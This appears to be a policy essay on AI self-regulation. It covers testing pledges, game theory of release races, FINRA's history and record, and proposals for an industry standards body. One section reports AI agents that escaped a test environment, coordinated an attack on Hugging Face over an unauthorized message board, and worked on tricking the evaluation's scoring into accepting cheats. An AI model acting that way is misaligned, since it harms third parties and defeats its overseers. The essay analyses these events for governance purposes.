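More outside testing would help with the lack of an external check, and several companies now favour it. In September, Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. But in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that testers alone could change a company's behaviour. She said they would need measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside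 the company, and a rule requiring the company to fix what they found. Under self-regulation, the company can still ignore the testers' report or change the rule they found it had broken.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reports. That week, 21 countries and the European Commission took a similar view in a joint statement. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, signed the first version, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Another country joined by the next day.

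The statement calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds.

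As worded, the first request is for companies, not legislatures, to develop the testing protocols. A developer could therefore claim to comply by making tests compulsory under its own policy, although news coverage described the request as a call for mandatory testing and its signatories probably meant it that way.

The list of signatories also limits what the statement can achieve. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and the United States and China are home to most frontier developers. Not signing does not always mean opposition, though. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

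Diplomacy since then has produced more voluntary promises. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments agreed that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a separate Paris Call that promised mechanisms for shutting models down. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacked enforcement power.

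Some critics would build on the companies' work instead of replacing it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting AI executives' proposal for common standards, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the September accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. This position accepts the argument that developers have the relevant knowledge, but rejects the idea that they should have the last word. Its weakness is that companies might come to dominate the body meant to supervise them.

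### Two labs and a month of testing

An example from game theory shows why competitive pressure can override good intentions. Two labs have each finished a model and must choose whether to test it for another month or release it now, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, such as revenue, investment and its own safety. Lab A's result is listed first.

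| | Lab B tests | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Lab A releases now** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 8 by testing and 10 by releasing. If Lab B releases, Lab A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. So whatever Lab B does, Lab A gains 2 by releasing, and Lab B faces the same choice. Game theorists call releasing a dominant strategy. Both labs release and get 5 each, though each would have got 8 if both had tested.

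If there is no penalty for breaking a pledge to test, signing one doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and both labs still release. A pledge might help if the labs only needed to agree on a plan, but here each lab gains by breaking the pledge even when it trusts the other to keep it.

Suppose a lab expects to lose an amount F as a penalty for releasing early. If its rival tests, the lab gets 10 − F by releasing early and 8 by testing. If its rival releases early, the lab gets 5 − F by doing the same and 3 by testing. In both cases, testing is better if F is greater than 2.

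F is the expected penalty, so the actual fine has to be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. With a 25% chance of detection, a fine of P has an expected cost of 0.25 × P, so P must exceed 8, which is everything a lab earns when both labs test. Better inspection would reduce the fine needed. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, any fine above 4 would be enough.

The penalty must also apply to both labs. If only Lab A faces it, Lab A tests and Lab B releases, which gives Lab A 3 and Lab B 10. Zuckerberg's fear about China is the same problem on a larger scale. The example supports rules that cover every competitor where possible. Where that isn't possible, it doesn't settle whether the extra safety is worth the loss of competitive position, because it counts only the labs' gains and not the effects on anyone else.

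The example also leaves out that real labs release models repeatedly, so they can punish one another. Suppose each lab tests for as long as the other does, and both release early forever after the first breach. A lab that breaks the agreement gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, it does at least as well by keeping the agreement when 3d/(1 − d) is at least 2, or d is at least 0.4. Labs with moderately patient leaders could therefore cooperate without a regulator.

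That result depends on each lab noticing when the other cheats, which is hard when testing happens in private. It also depends on both labs caring about later rounds, and a lab that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may hardly care about them. With six or seven competitors, one impatient company can end the arrangement for the rest.

Reputation works like a penalty. If a lab would lose more than 2 in trust by releasing early, it will test even if no law requires it. A shared interest in avoiding disaster can have the same effect. If an untested release carries a 1% chance of a disaster in which the lab would lose 300, the expected loss is 3, so the lab waits.

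A lab deciding whether to release a model counts only its own losses. Suppose a release would gain the lab 2 but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 100 to the lab and 10,000 to everyone else. The lab's expected loss is 1, so it releases, even though the total expected loss is 101. Self-interest therefore protects the public much less when most of the harm would fall on others than when the developer itself would suffer badly.

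### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was running in separate environments, used an unauthorized message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents coordinated the attack there over several days. Greenblatt writes that agents also worked for days on ways to trick the evaluation's scoring system into accepting cheats.

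Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, which it had already reported to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but did limited immediate harm, and that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

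Defenders of self-regulation can point to OpenAI's later conduct. The company published its findings and called the incident a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). It also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributed it to models that had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A company concerned only with its image would have had reason to keep the first explanation.

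By September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Because OpenAI's response to the incident included asking for a law, it would be an odd example of successful self-regulation.

OpenAI's conduct before the break-in is harder to defend. If *The New York Times* was right that executives dismissed staff warnings, then people inside the company understood the danger, which supports the argument from knowledge, but lacked the power to act on it. An outside body might have given those employees somewhere else to take their warnings, although it is far from certain that a regulator would have acted in time.

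The attack by OpenAI's models also harmed a company, Hugging Face, that had not agreed to take part in the test. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Lawsuits followed, so the courts may yet impose some of the discipline that defenders of self-regulation expect from them, but in the meantime Hugging Face had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

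The investigation had its own limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

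A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader preferred the approach of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to investigation when an incident is severe enough. That seems right for serious cases. OpenAI's openness was useful, but a less cooperative developer could have refused to let anyone in.

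The most popular proposal for a baseline, a rule requiring testing before release, would not have helped here, as it would not have in OpenAI's earlier GitHub escape. The break-in happened during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI used only internally. Rules on securing test environments and monitoring the agents inside them would have been more relevant, but crudely written rules could do damage. According to a report listed in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to fight off the attack because the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence. A law that made those safeguards compulsory, with no exception for defenders, would have made that problem worse.

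One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has slowed down without being forced to, which critics of self-regulation sometimes imply no company will do. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

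Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay.

In terms of the two-lab example, Anthropic has chosen to test without any assurance that its rivals will, which the simple version of the example predicts it wouldn't do. Its leaders may put more weight on future rounds, reputation or the risk of disaster than the table assumes. Whatever their reasons, the decision is evidence that voluntary restraint can go beyond publishing documents.

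The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than a tenth of the length of the delay. One likely reason is that other developers keep working while Anthropic waits.

The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be far wrong. It also measures only one benefit. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next system harder to steal or easier to control, the pause would be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Still, the estimate suggests that a developer acting alone can't delay dangerous capabilities by much, as Anthropic itself argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

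Anthropic can also change its mind. No outsider can make it finish the security work before training starts in January, or check the work against a standard that Anthropic did not choose. A rule that applied to every developer could fix both problems, but it would have to define adequate security, and a poor definition might turn a serious effort into paperwork.

The six-week delay will also be a modest test of Zuckerberg's warning that a one-month delay could cost the United States its lead. If American companies are still ahead in the spring, the warning will look weaker but won't have been refuted, because a pause in training at one company puts much less at risk than a rule that held up releases at all of them.

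## How FINRA works and how well it has worked

A developer that slows down alone does not slow its competitors, so most plans to replace self-regulation involve a body that can bind every competitor. The usual model is FINRA, a private non-profit company whose rules bind American securities brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. It oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

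### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to police the securities markets, but it let the stock exchanges keep governing their own members. Brokers who traded outside the exchanges had no similar body to govern them. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision, and in 1939 they founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

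The government meant to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, then SEC chairman, said it would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and alter SROs' rules and to review their disciplinary decisions. Brokers did not generally have to join an SRO until 1983, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer points out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

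The worst failure came in the 1990s, when NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The SEC investigated and, in 1996, censured NASD for neglecting its duty to police the dealers. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

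NASD sold its interest in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. In July 2007 it merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the combined body took the name FINRA.

### Members, money and the board

A broker can't leave FINRA and keep serving the public. The U.S. Code's section on *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful for a firm to trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on an exchange where it is a member. In practice, FINRA is the only such association a broker can join.

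Firms pay FINRA according to their revenue, their trading volume and the number of their registered staff. FINRA also charges for services such as qualification exams, and stock exchanges pay it to watch their markets. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating expenses for the year at $1,224 million, about a tenth less than in the 2025 budget. FINRA budgets as though it will collect no fines and ignores fines when it sets pay, so its staff have no financial reason to fine a firm. Because membership is compulsory, no firm can threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

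FINRA says its board has 22 seats, with eleven for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the other governors. The U.S. Code requires only that members have fair representation and that at least one director speak for investors and the companies that issue securities. FINRA's own by-laws also require public governors to outnumber industry governors.

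A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker but may have had one in the past, and people who understand brokerage well enough to govern it have usually worked in it. The eleven current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler, a retired Morgan Stanley executive and several former regulators. In 2017 the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, reported that six of 13 current and recent public governors appeared to have conflicts of interest. Waddell, in *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts*, notes that one was co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund. *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*, in Financial Planning, quotes Nell Minow, an expert on corporate governance, as saying that industry needs at least a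 generation to capture a government agency but only "five minutes" to capture a self-regulator. The Nasdaq affair suggests that she was exaggerating a real problem.

The SEC's powers over FINRA are the main safeguard. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC can add to or delete FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties, remove its officers for wilful misconduct and, in the extreme case, revoke its registration. Congress has its audit office check how well the SEC supervises FINRA.

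### How one rule came into force

FINRA's rule on "restricted firms", Rule 4111, went through every stage of this system. Some brokerages hire many people with bad disciplinary records and may not have the money to pay customers who win compensation. Rule 4111 lets FINRA identify such firms each year and make them set aside cash in a restricted account.

FINRA published its first proposal in 2019 and filed the rule with the SEC on 16 November 2020. The SEC opened it to public comment on 4 December (SEC 2020). PIABA supported the new restrictions but objected to FINRA's plan to keep the names of restricted firms private. It argued in its *Comment Letter* that investors would be unable to make informed decisions about whom to trust with their money. FINRA amended the rule twice during the review but kept the names private.

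The SEC must approve a proposed rule if it is consistent with the securities laws, and reject it otherwise. It has 45 days from publication to decide or to open formal proceedings, and can extend that to 90. Formal proceedings can extend the total to 240 days, and if the SEC hasn't decided by then, the rule takes effect. According to the Federal Register, the SEC approved Rule 4111 on 30 July 2021, which was 238 days after the proposal was published.

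FINRA carried out the first annual evaluation in June 2022. By then it had come to agree with PIABA about publicity and had proposed a second rule change to show the "restricted" label on BrokerCheck, its public database of brokers. The brokerage Cetera objected that the stigma might cause a labelled firm to fail. FINRA went ahead and began publishing the label in June 2023, about four years after the first proposal.

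FINRA can act much faster on smaller matters. A new fee or interpretation of an existing rule takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, though the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. A full rule can also take effect at once if the SEC thinks investors need immediate protection. So the advocates' claim that SROs are fast holds for updating the details of a rule but is doubtful for a contested new duty.

### From an examination to a federal court

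Suppose an examiner visiting a brokerage notices that one broker has been trading shares in a retired customer's account dozens of times a month. The broker has earned large commissions and the account has shrunk. In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific concern, such as a complaint.

If the problem were minor, the firm would correct it and the matter would end informally. This one is serious, so the examiner refers it to FINRA's enforcement lawyers, who demand trading records and question the broker under oath. FINRA is a private body with no subpoena power, but it can suspend or expel members who refuse to answer.

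Most cases end in a settlement. The firm signs a letter accepting FINRA's findings and a penalty, usually without admitting or denying the findings, and gives up its right to appeal. FINRA then publishes the letter.

If the firm or broker contests the case, a hearing officer employed by FINRA hears it, normally alongside two panellists from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has both industry and non-industry members. A firm or broker that loses there has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC decides whether the conduct took place, whether it broke the rules and whether FINRA applied them properly. It can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive, but it can't increase one. The last appeal is to a federal court of appeals.

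Few cases go that far, but those that do can take many years. In 2006 the broker John Saad claimed false expenses from his employer, and FINRA later barred him from the industry. In *Saad v. SEC*, the appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the SEC in 2013 and again in 2017 before upholding the bar in 2020. In 2024 the same court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA then changed its procedure.

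### FINRA's record

FINRA costs taxpayers nothing directly, although brokers presumably pass some of its fees on to customers. It also has technical capacity that a government agency might struggle to pay for. Its computers process an average of 885 billion market events a day, and in 2025 it referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC and other authorities. The exchanges pay FINRA for surveillance they could do themselves, which is some evidence that it does this work well.

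FINRA's record on punishment is more disputed. The 2020 to 2024 figures below come from its *Key Statistics*, and the 2025 figures come from its annual report, which may count some cases differently. Restitution is money that FINRA orders firms or brokers to return to customers.

| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended | Restitution ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 375 | $25.2 million |
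| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 386 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 328 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 257 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 354 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 235 | $17.1 million |

FINRA mostly punishes individuals and seldom expels a firm. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerages that fund it more than the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Executives of small brokerages told InvestmentNews for *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back.

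Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks the fines are too low. He has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". FINRA's fines came to $77.6 million in 2025. Only ten were for $1 million or more, down from 15 the year before, and only two reached $5 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Even $5 million is very little to a national brokerage, especially one that expects some breaches to go unnoticed. FINRA can impose larger fines, and in 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest until then.

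FINRA says it sets fines according to the facts of each case and its published guidelines, never according to how much revenue it needs. That answers the suspicion that it fines firms to raise money, but not Bennett's argument.

The same accounts record $150 million in rebates to member firms, nearly twice what FINRA collected in fines. It is reasonable for a non-profit that has charged too much to return the surplus, but FINRA also cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700 that year, and some of the money could have paid for examiners. In *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*, published by Chief Investment Officer, the lawyer Brian Rubin suggests that FINRA now prefers to have firms fix less serious problems instead of punishing them. A strong stock market, which tends to produce fewer complaints, and a shrinking number of firms may also explain part of the fall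 in cases.

The restricted-firm rule has attracted the most specific criticism. SLCG Economic Consulting, which often supplies expert witnesses to investors suing brokers, searched BrokerCheck and found that FINRA had labelled no firms as restricted in the first year. From public records of complaints, regulatory actions and ties to expelled firms, SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought should have the label. Rozen (2024), in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, asked FINRA about the lack of labels. A spokesperson replied that the evaluation had started in June 2023 and "is ongoing", but would not say whether FINRA had designated any firm.

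That reply is more plausible because the process is slow. FINRA assessed one brokerage, Spartan Capital Securities, as of 1 June 2025. The firm's 110 registered staff had twelve pending matters, such as complaints, or 0.109 per person, which exceeded the threshold of 0.05. It also had too many people from expelled firms. FINRA's staff designated it a restricted firm on 23 February 2026, almost nine months after the assessment date, and told it to deposit $1,851,000. At that pace, the first labels from the June 2023 evaluation would have been due in late February 2024, about a month before Rozen's article, so slightly slower cases could still have been open when it appeared. Slowness would not explain what happened to the 2022 evaluation.

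Some firms also escaped the label by changing their behaviour. FINRA gave firms over the threshold one chance to dismiss enough staff to get back under it, and lawyers for brokerages told Rozen that most of their clients had done everything they could to stay below it. If the rule was meant to stop firms from accumulating brokers with bad records, an empty list could be a sign of success, although dismissed brokers can look for work at other firms.

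Spartan Capital asked for a hearing, and in July 2026 a FINRA hearing officer sent the designation back to the staff for further consideration (*Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC*, 2026). That left the matter open more than 13 months after the assessment date. Under the rule, a firm contesting its first designation has to deposit at most a quarter of the sum in the meantime. The hearing and the deposit limit protect firms that a mistaken designation could put out of business. But the case also shows that a well-funded SRO with 3,700 employees can take more than a year to decide whether one small firm is dangerous.

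### The electric grid and nuclear power

Two other American industries have relied on their own regulatory bodies, and the history of each helps explain when this kind of regulation works.

Electric utilities formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout across the north-east. Its standards were voluntary for almost four decades. In August 2003 an Ohio utility let trees grow into its power lines while its alarm software was failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that the utility and its regional coordinator had broken several of NERC's standards. In response to the blackout, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made such standards compulsory under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the first set became enforceable in 2007.

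FERC has less control over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but as Thomas notes, it can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. NERC does benefit from utilities sharing a network. One company's mistake can cut off its neighbours' power within minutes, so every utility wants the others to follow the rules. NERC also benefits because blackouts are impossible to hide and engineers can usually work out what caused them.

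The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. It shares the grades with the other companies' chief executives but not with the public, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Every American nuclear operator is a member, although no law requires it. The companies joined because they believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

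Unplanned reactor shutdowns, one of the industry's main measures of safety, became far less common over the next two decades. INPO can't take all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also tightening its rules then. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO had pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

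### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI does not yet have a strong public regulator. CAISI tests models only by agreement, and no federal agency has a standing statutory power to stop a release because a model is unsafe. An SRO backed only by improvised measures, such as the export controls on Fable 5, would be much weaker than FINRA, whose members know what the SEC can do.

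AI failures can be only partly measured. Investigators reconstructed much of the Hugging Face break-in from the agents' records, and an SRO could count escapes from test environments much as INPO counts reactor shutdowns. But a developer can keep an escape secret if it harms nobody outside the company, whereas FINRA collects trading data itself. The catastrophes people worry about most have never happened, so a regulator would have to use test results to judge whether the risk was falling, and experts still disagree about how to interpret those results.

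Developers suffer from one another's accidents to some extent. After the government disabled Fable 5, Thomas writes, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh restrictions on all of them, as American nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island in 1979. A smaller failure can instead help competitors, because customers who leave one developer are likely to go to another. The nuclear operators mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor.

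The number of members matters too. FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 firms without most investors noticing. A body with six or seven frontier developers would find it much harder to threaten expulsion, because losing one could disrupt millions of customers. Each developer would also have far more influence over the rules than any single broker has at FINRA. INPO worked with only a few dozen companies, but their chief executives feared another accident more than they feared each other.

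## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for AI

In 2026 the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI went from a law student's article to a White House proposal in less than three months. The proposal then stalled, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a version without the government supervision that FINRA works under.

### From an article to a White House draft

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made his case on 29 April. He wanted Congress to build on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most large developers had already joined, by making membership compulsory and creating an agency to supervise it. The Forum would write binding rules on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but would not cover job losses or copyright.

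Google took up the structure two months later in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) and links to Thomas's article. Anthropic and OpenAI also published plans for federal governance that month.

Also in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic probably switched the models off because a company can't easily check every customer's nationality. The White House then pressured OpenAI, which significantly changed its next model before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

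Export controls set no safety standard for developers to meet. Anthropic could not get its models back by passing a known test, so it had to negotiate. Developers complained about the unpredictability. Officials were also uncomfortable and privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A FINRA-style body offered the companies clearer rules and the government a better tool.

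Hassabis's essay of 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a federally overseen standards body that would test the most capable models before release. His rivals were unusually supportive. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like a licensing regime, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Cato Institute has sketched its own version, in which accredited evaluators would test some frontier models before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards.

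Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Its backers hoped to satisfy banks worried about AI-enabled hacking as well as developers tired of inconsistent treatment, and both industries would help set the safety standards. Much was still undecided, including who would pay, which tests the body would run and the SEC's exact role.

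A draft executive order to create a FINRA-style body for AI failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the White House had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社, in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), also blames a lack of consensus within the AI industry.

### The labs go ahead alone

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting as a working group since July, at first to design a partnership with federal oversight. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks began before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called, on 12 September, for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would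 proceed without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. They have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming the group's chief executive.

According to Stan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify outside auditors and set standards for testing and incident reports. As of early December, there is no public sign that it has launched. The founders have not said who would sit on its board, how it would make decisions or what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

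The White House accord requires each of the three companies to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so the first auditors will probably start work before the Standards Authority can certify anyone.

Meta is not part of the group. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry standards body. The proposed body's main job would be testing before release, and Zuckerberg probably objected for the reason he gives publicly against such review, that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead over China. He may also not have wanted to follow standards that three competitors had drafted.

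### The designs compared

| | Thomas, July version | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Bessent plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Compulsory for US developers above 10²⁶ operations | Any company that has developed a frontier model | Labs whose models reach set scores on benchmarks | Unknown | The three founders so far |
| Board | Independent majority; members elect the industry governors | Independent and industry directors, in no stated ratio | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unknown | Unknown |
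| Who writes the rules | The body's technical staff, for approval by the board and supervisor | The body, working with federal experts | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | AI and financial companies would have a joint role | The body |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided | Unknown |
| Staff | Permanent experts, plus engineers on loan from members | Experts on market pay, with security clearances | "World-class technical talent" | Unknown | Chief executive not yet named |
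| Supervisor | Agency built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but no agency named | SEC | None |
| Power over release | Model must pass tests, even for internal use | Developer certifies its own compliance | Review voluntary at first, then a required pass | Undecided | Unknown |

Google's corporate paper is milder than the essay by the head of its laboratory. It relies at first on self-certification and annual audits of procedure. Auditors would give a developer a chance to fix what they found before finalizing their report, which they would send to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026) called these audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, although the paper says developers could later have to undergo audits of the models themselves.

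Hassabis would eventually keep a model that failed its assessment off the American market. He also wants the body to develop tests that the labs have never seen, so they can't train their models to pass them. The body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough.

### Thomas's reasons

Thomas's proposal explains how the body would work in much more detail than the others do, and he revised parts of it between April and July. He originally gave every member company a seat on the board. He now wants members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, because a company with a guaranteed seat can push for rules that mainly burden its rivals, and because a seat for every company would make the board too large to work well once independent governors are added. He accepts that the founding companies might insist on their own seats for a transitional period.

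Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Thomas sees them as a defence against capture, voting blocs of companies that own shares in one another, and a supervisor with political motives. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so a new president could not replace them all at once.

A majority of two gives the independent governors only limited control of the board. If eight independents sit with six industry governors who vote together, the industry group needs only one independent to force a 7–7 tie, which would normally defeat a proposed rule, and two to pass a rule of its own. The choice of independents therefore matters a great deal. Under Thomas's system, a nominating committee puts forward each candidate, who then needs separate majorities among the industry governors and the sitting independents.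 He argues that this will produce independents whom the industry respects. It would also let the industry governors reject anyone they expected to be strict.

Thomas expects that an SRO left to itself would write one set of rules that satisfies its statute and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and impose its own rule if the SRO's response was inadequate. The threat of an imposed rule should usually be enough, since companies would rather draft the rule themselves. He would also limit the supervisor's edits to the SRO's subject matter, require it to give reasons and let the courts settle disputes, so that the supervisor doesn't take over the drafting altogether.

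The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. In April Thomas had wanted AI developers to pay fees instead. A levy spreads the cost across everyone who uses AI on American infrastructure, including users of foreign and open-weight models, and gives any one developer less financial leverage over its regulator. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. The levy would have to cover data centres that developers run for themselves, or those developers could avoid paying. The levy would still leave Google with some leverage, because it is a large computing provider as well as a developer.

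Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let a government agency offer. He wants the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) to have permanent staff who will become loyal to it, with engineers on loan from member companies to keep the staff's knowledge current. Each company would also have safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off an evaluation. They could keep the licence when they changed jobs but could lose it for misconduct, so an officer under pressure from executives would have a personal reason to refuse.

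### A cyber rule under supervision

In a hypothetical case, a FINRA-style body for AI sets a minimum test of hacking ability. Before deploying a new frontier model, even internally, a developer must let it attack a set of simulated company networks in a sealed environment. If the model breaks into any of them without human help, the developer must add safeguards, such as restricting access to vetted users, and show that they work. One member, Company R, has a model nearly ready and expects it to trigger the safeguard requirement.

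Under Thomas's design, Company R would struggle to keep the subject off the agenda, because the supervisor can request a rule and set a deadline. Its best chance is to weaken the draft rule. Some of its engineers may be on loan to the committee that writes the test, where they could argue over details few outsiders would notice.

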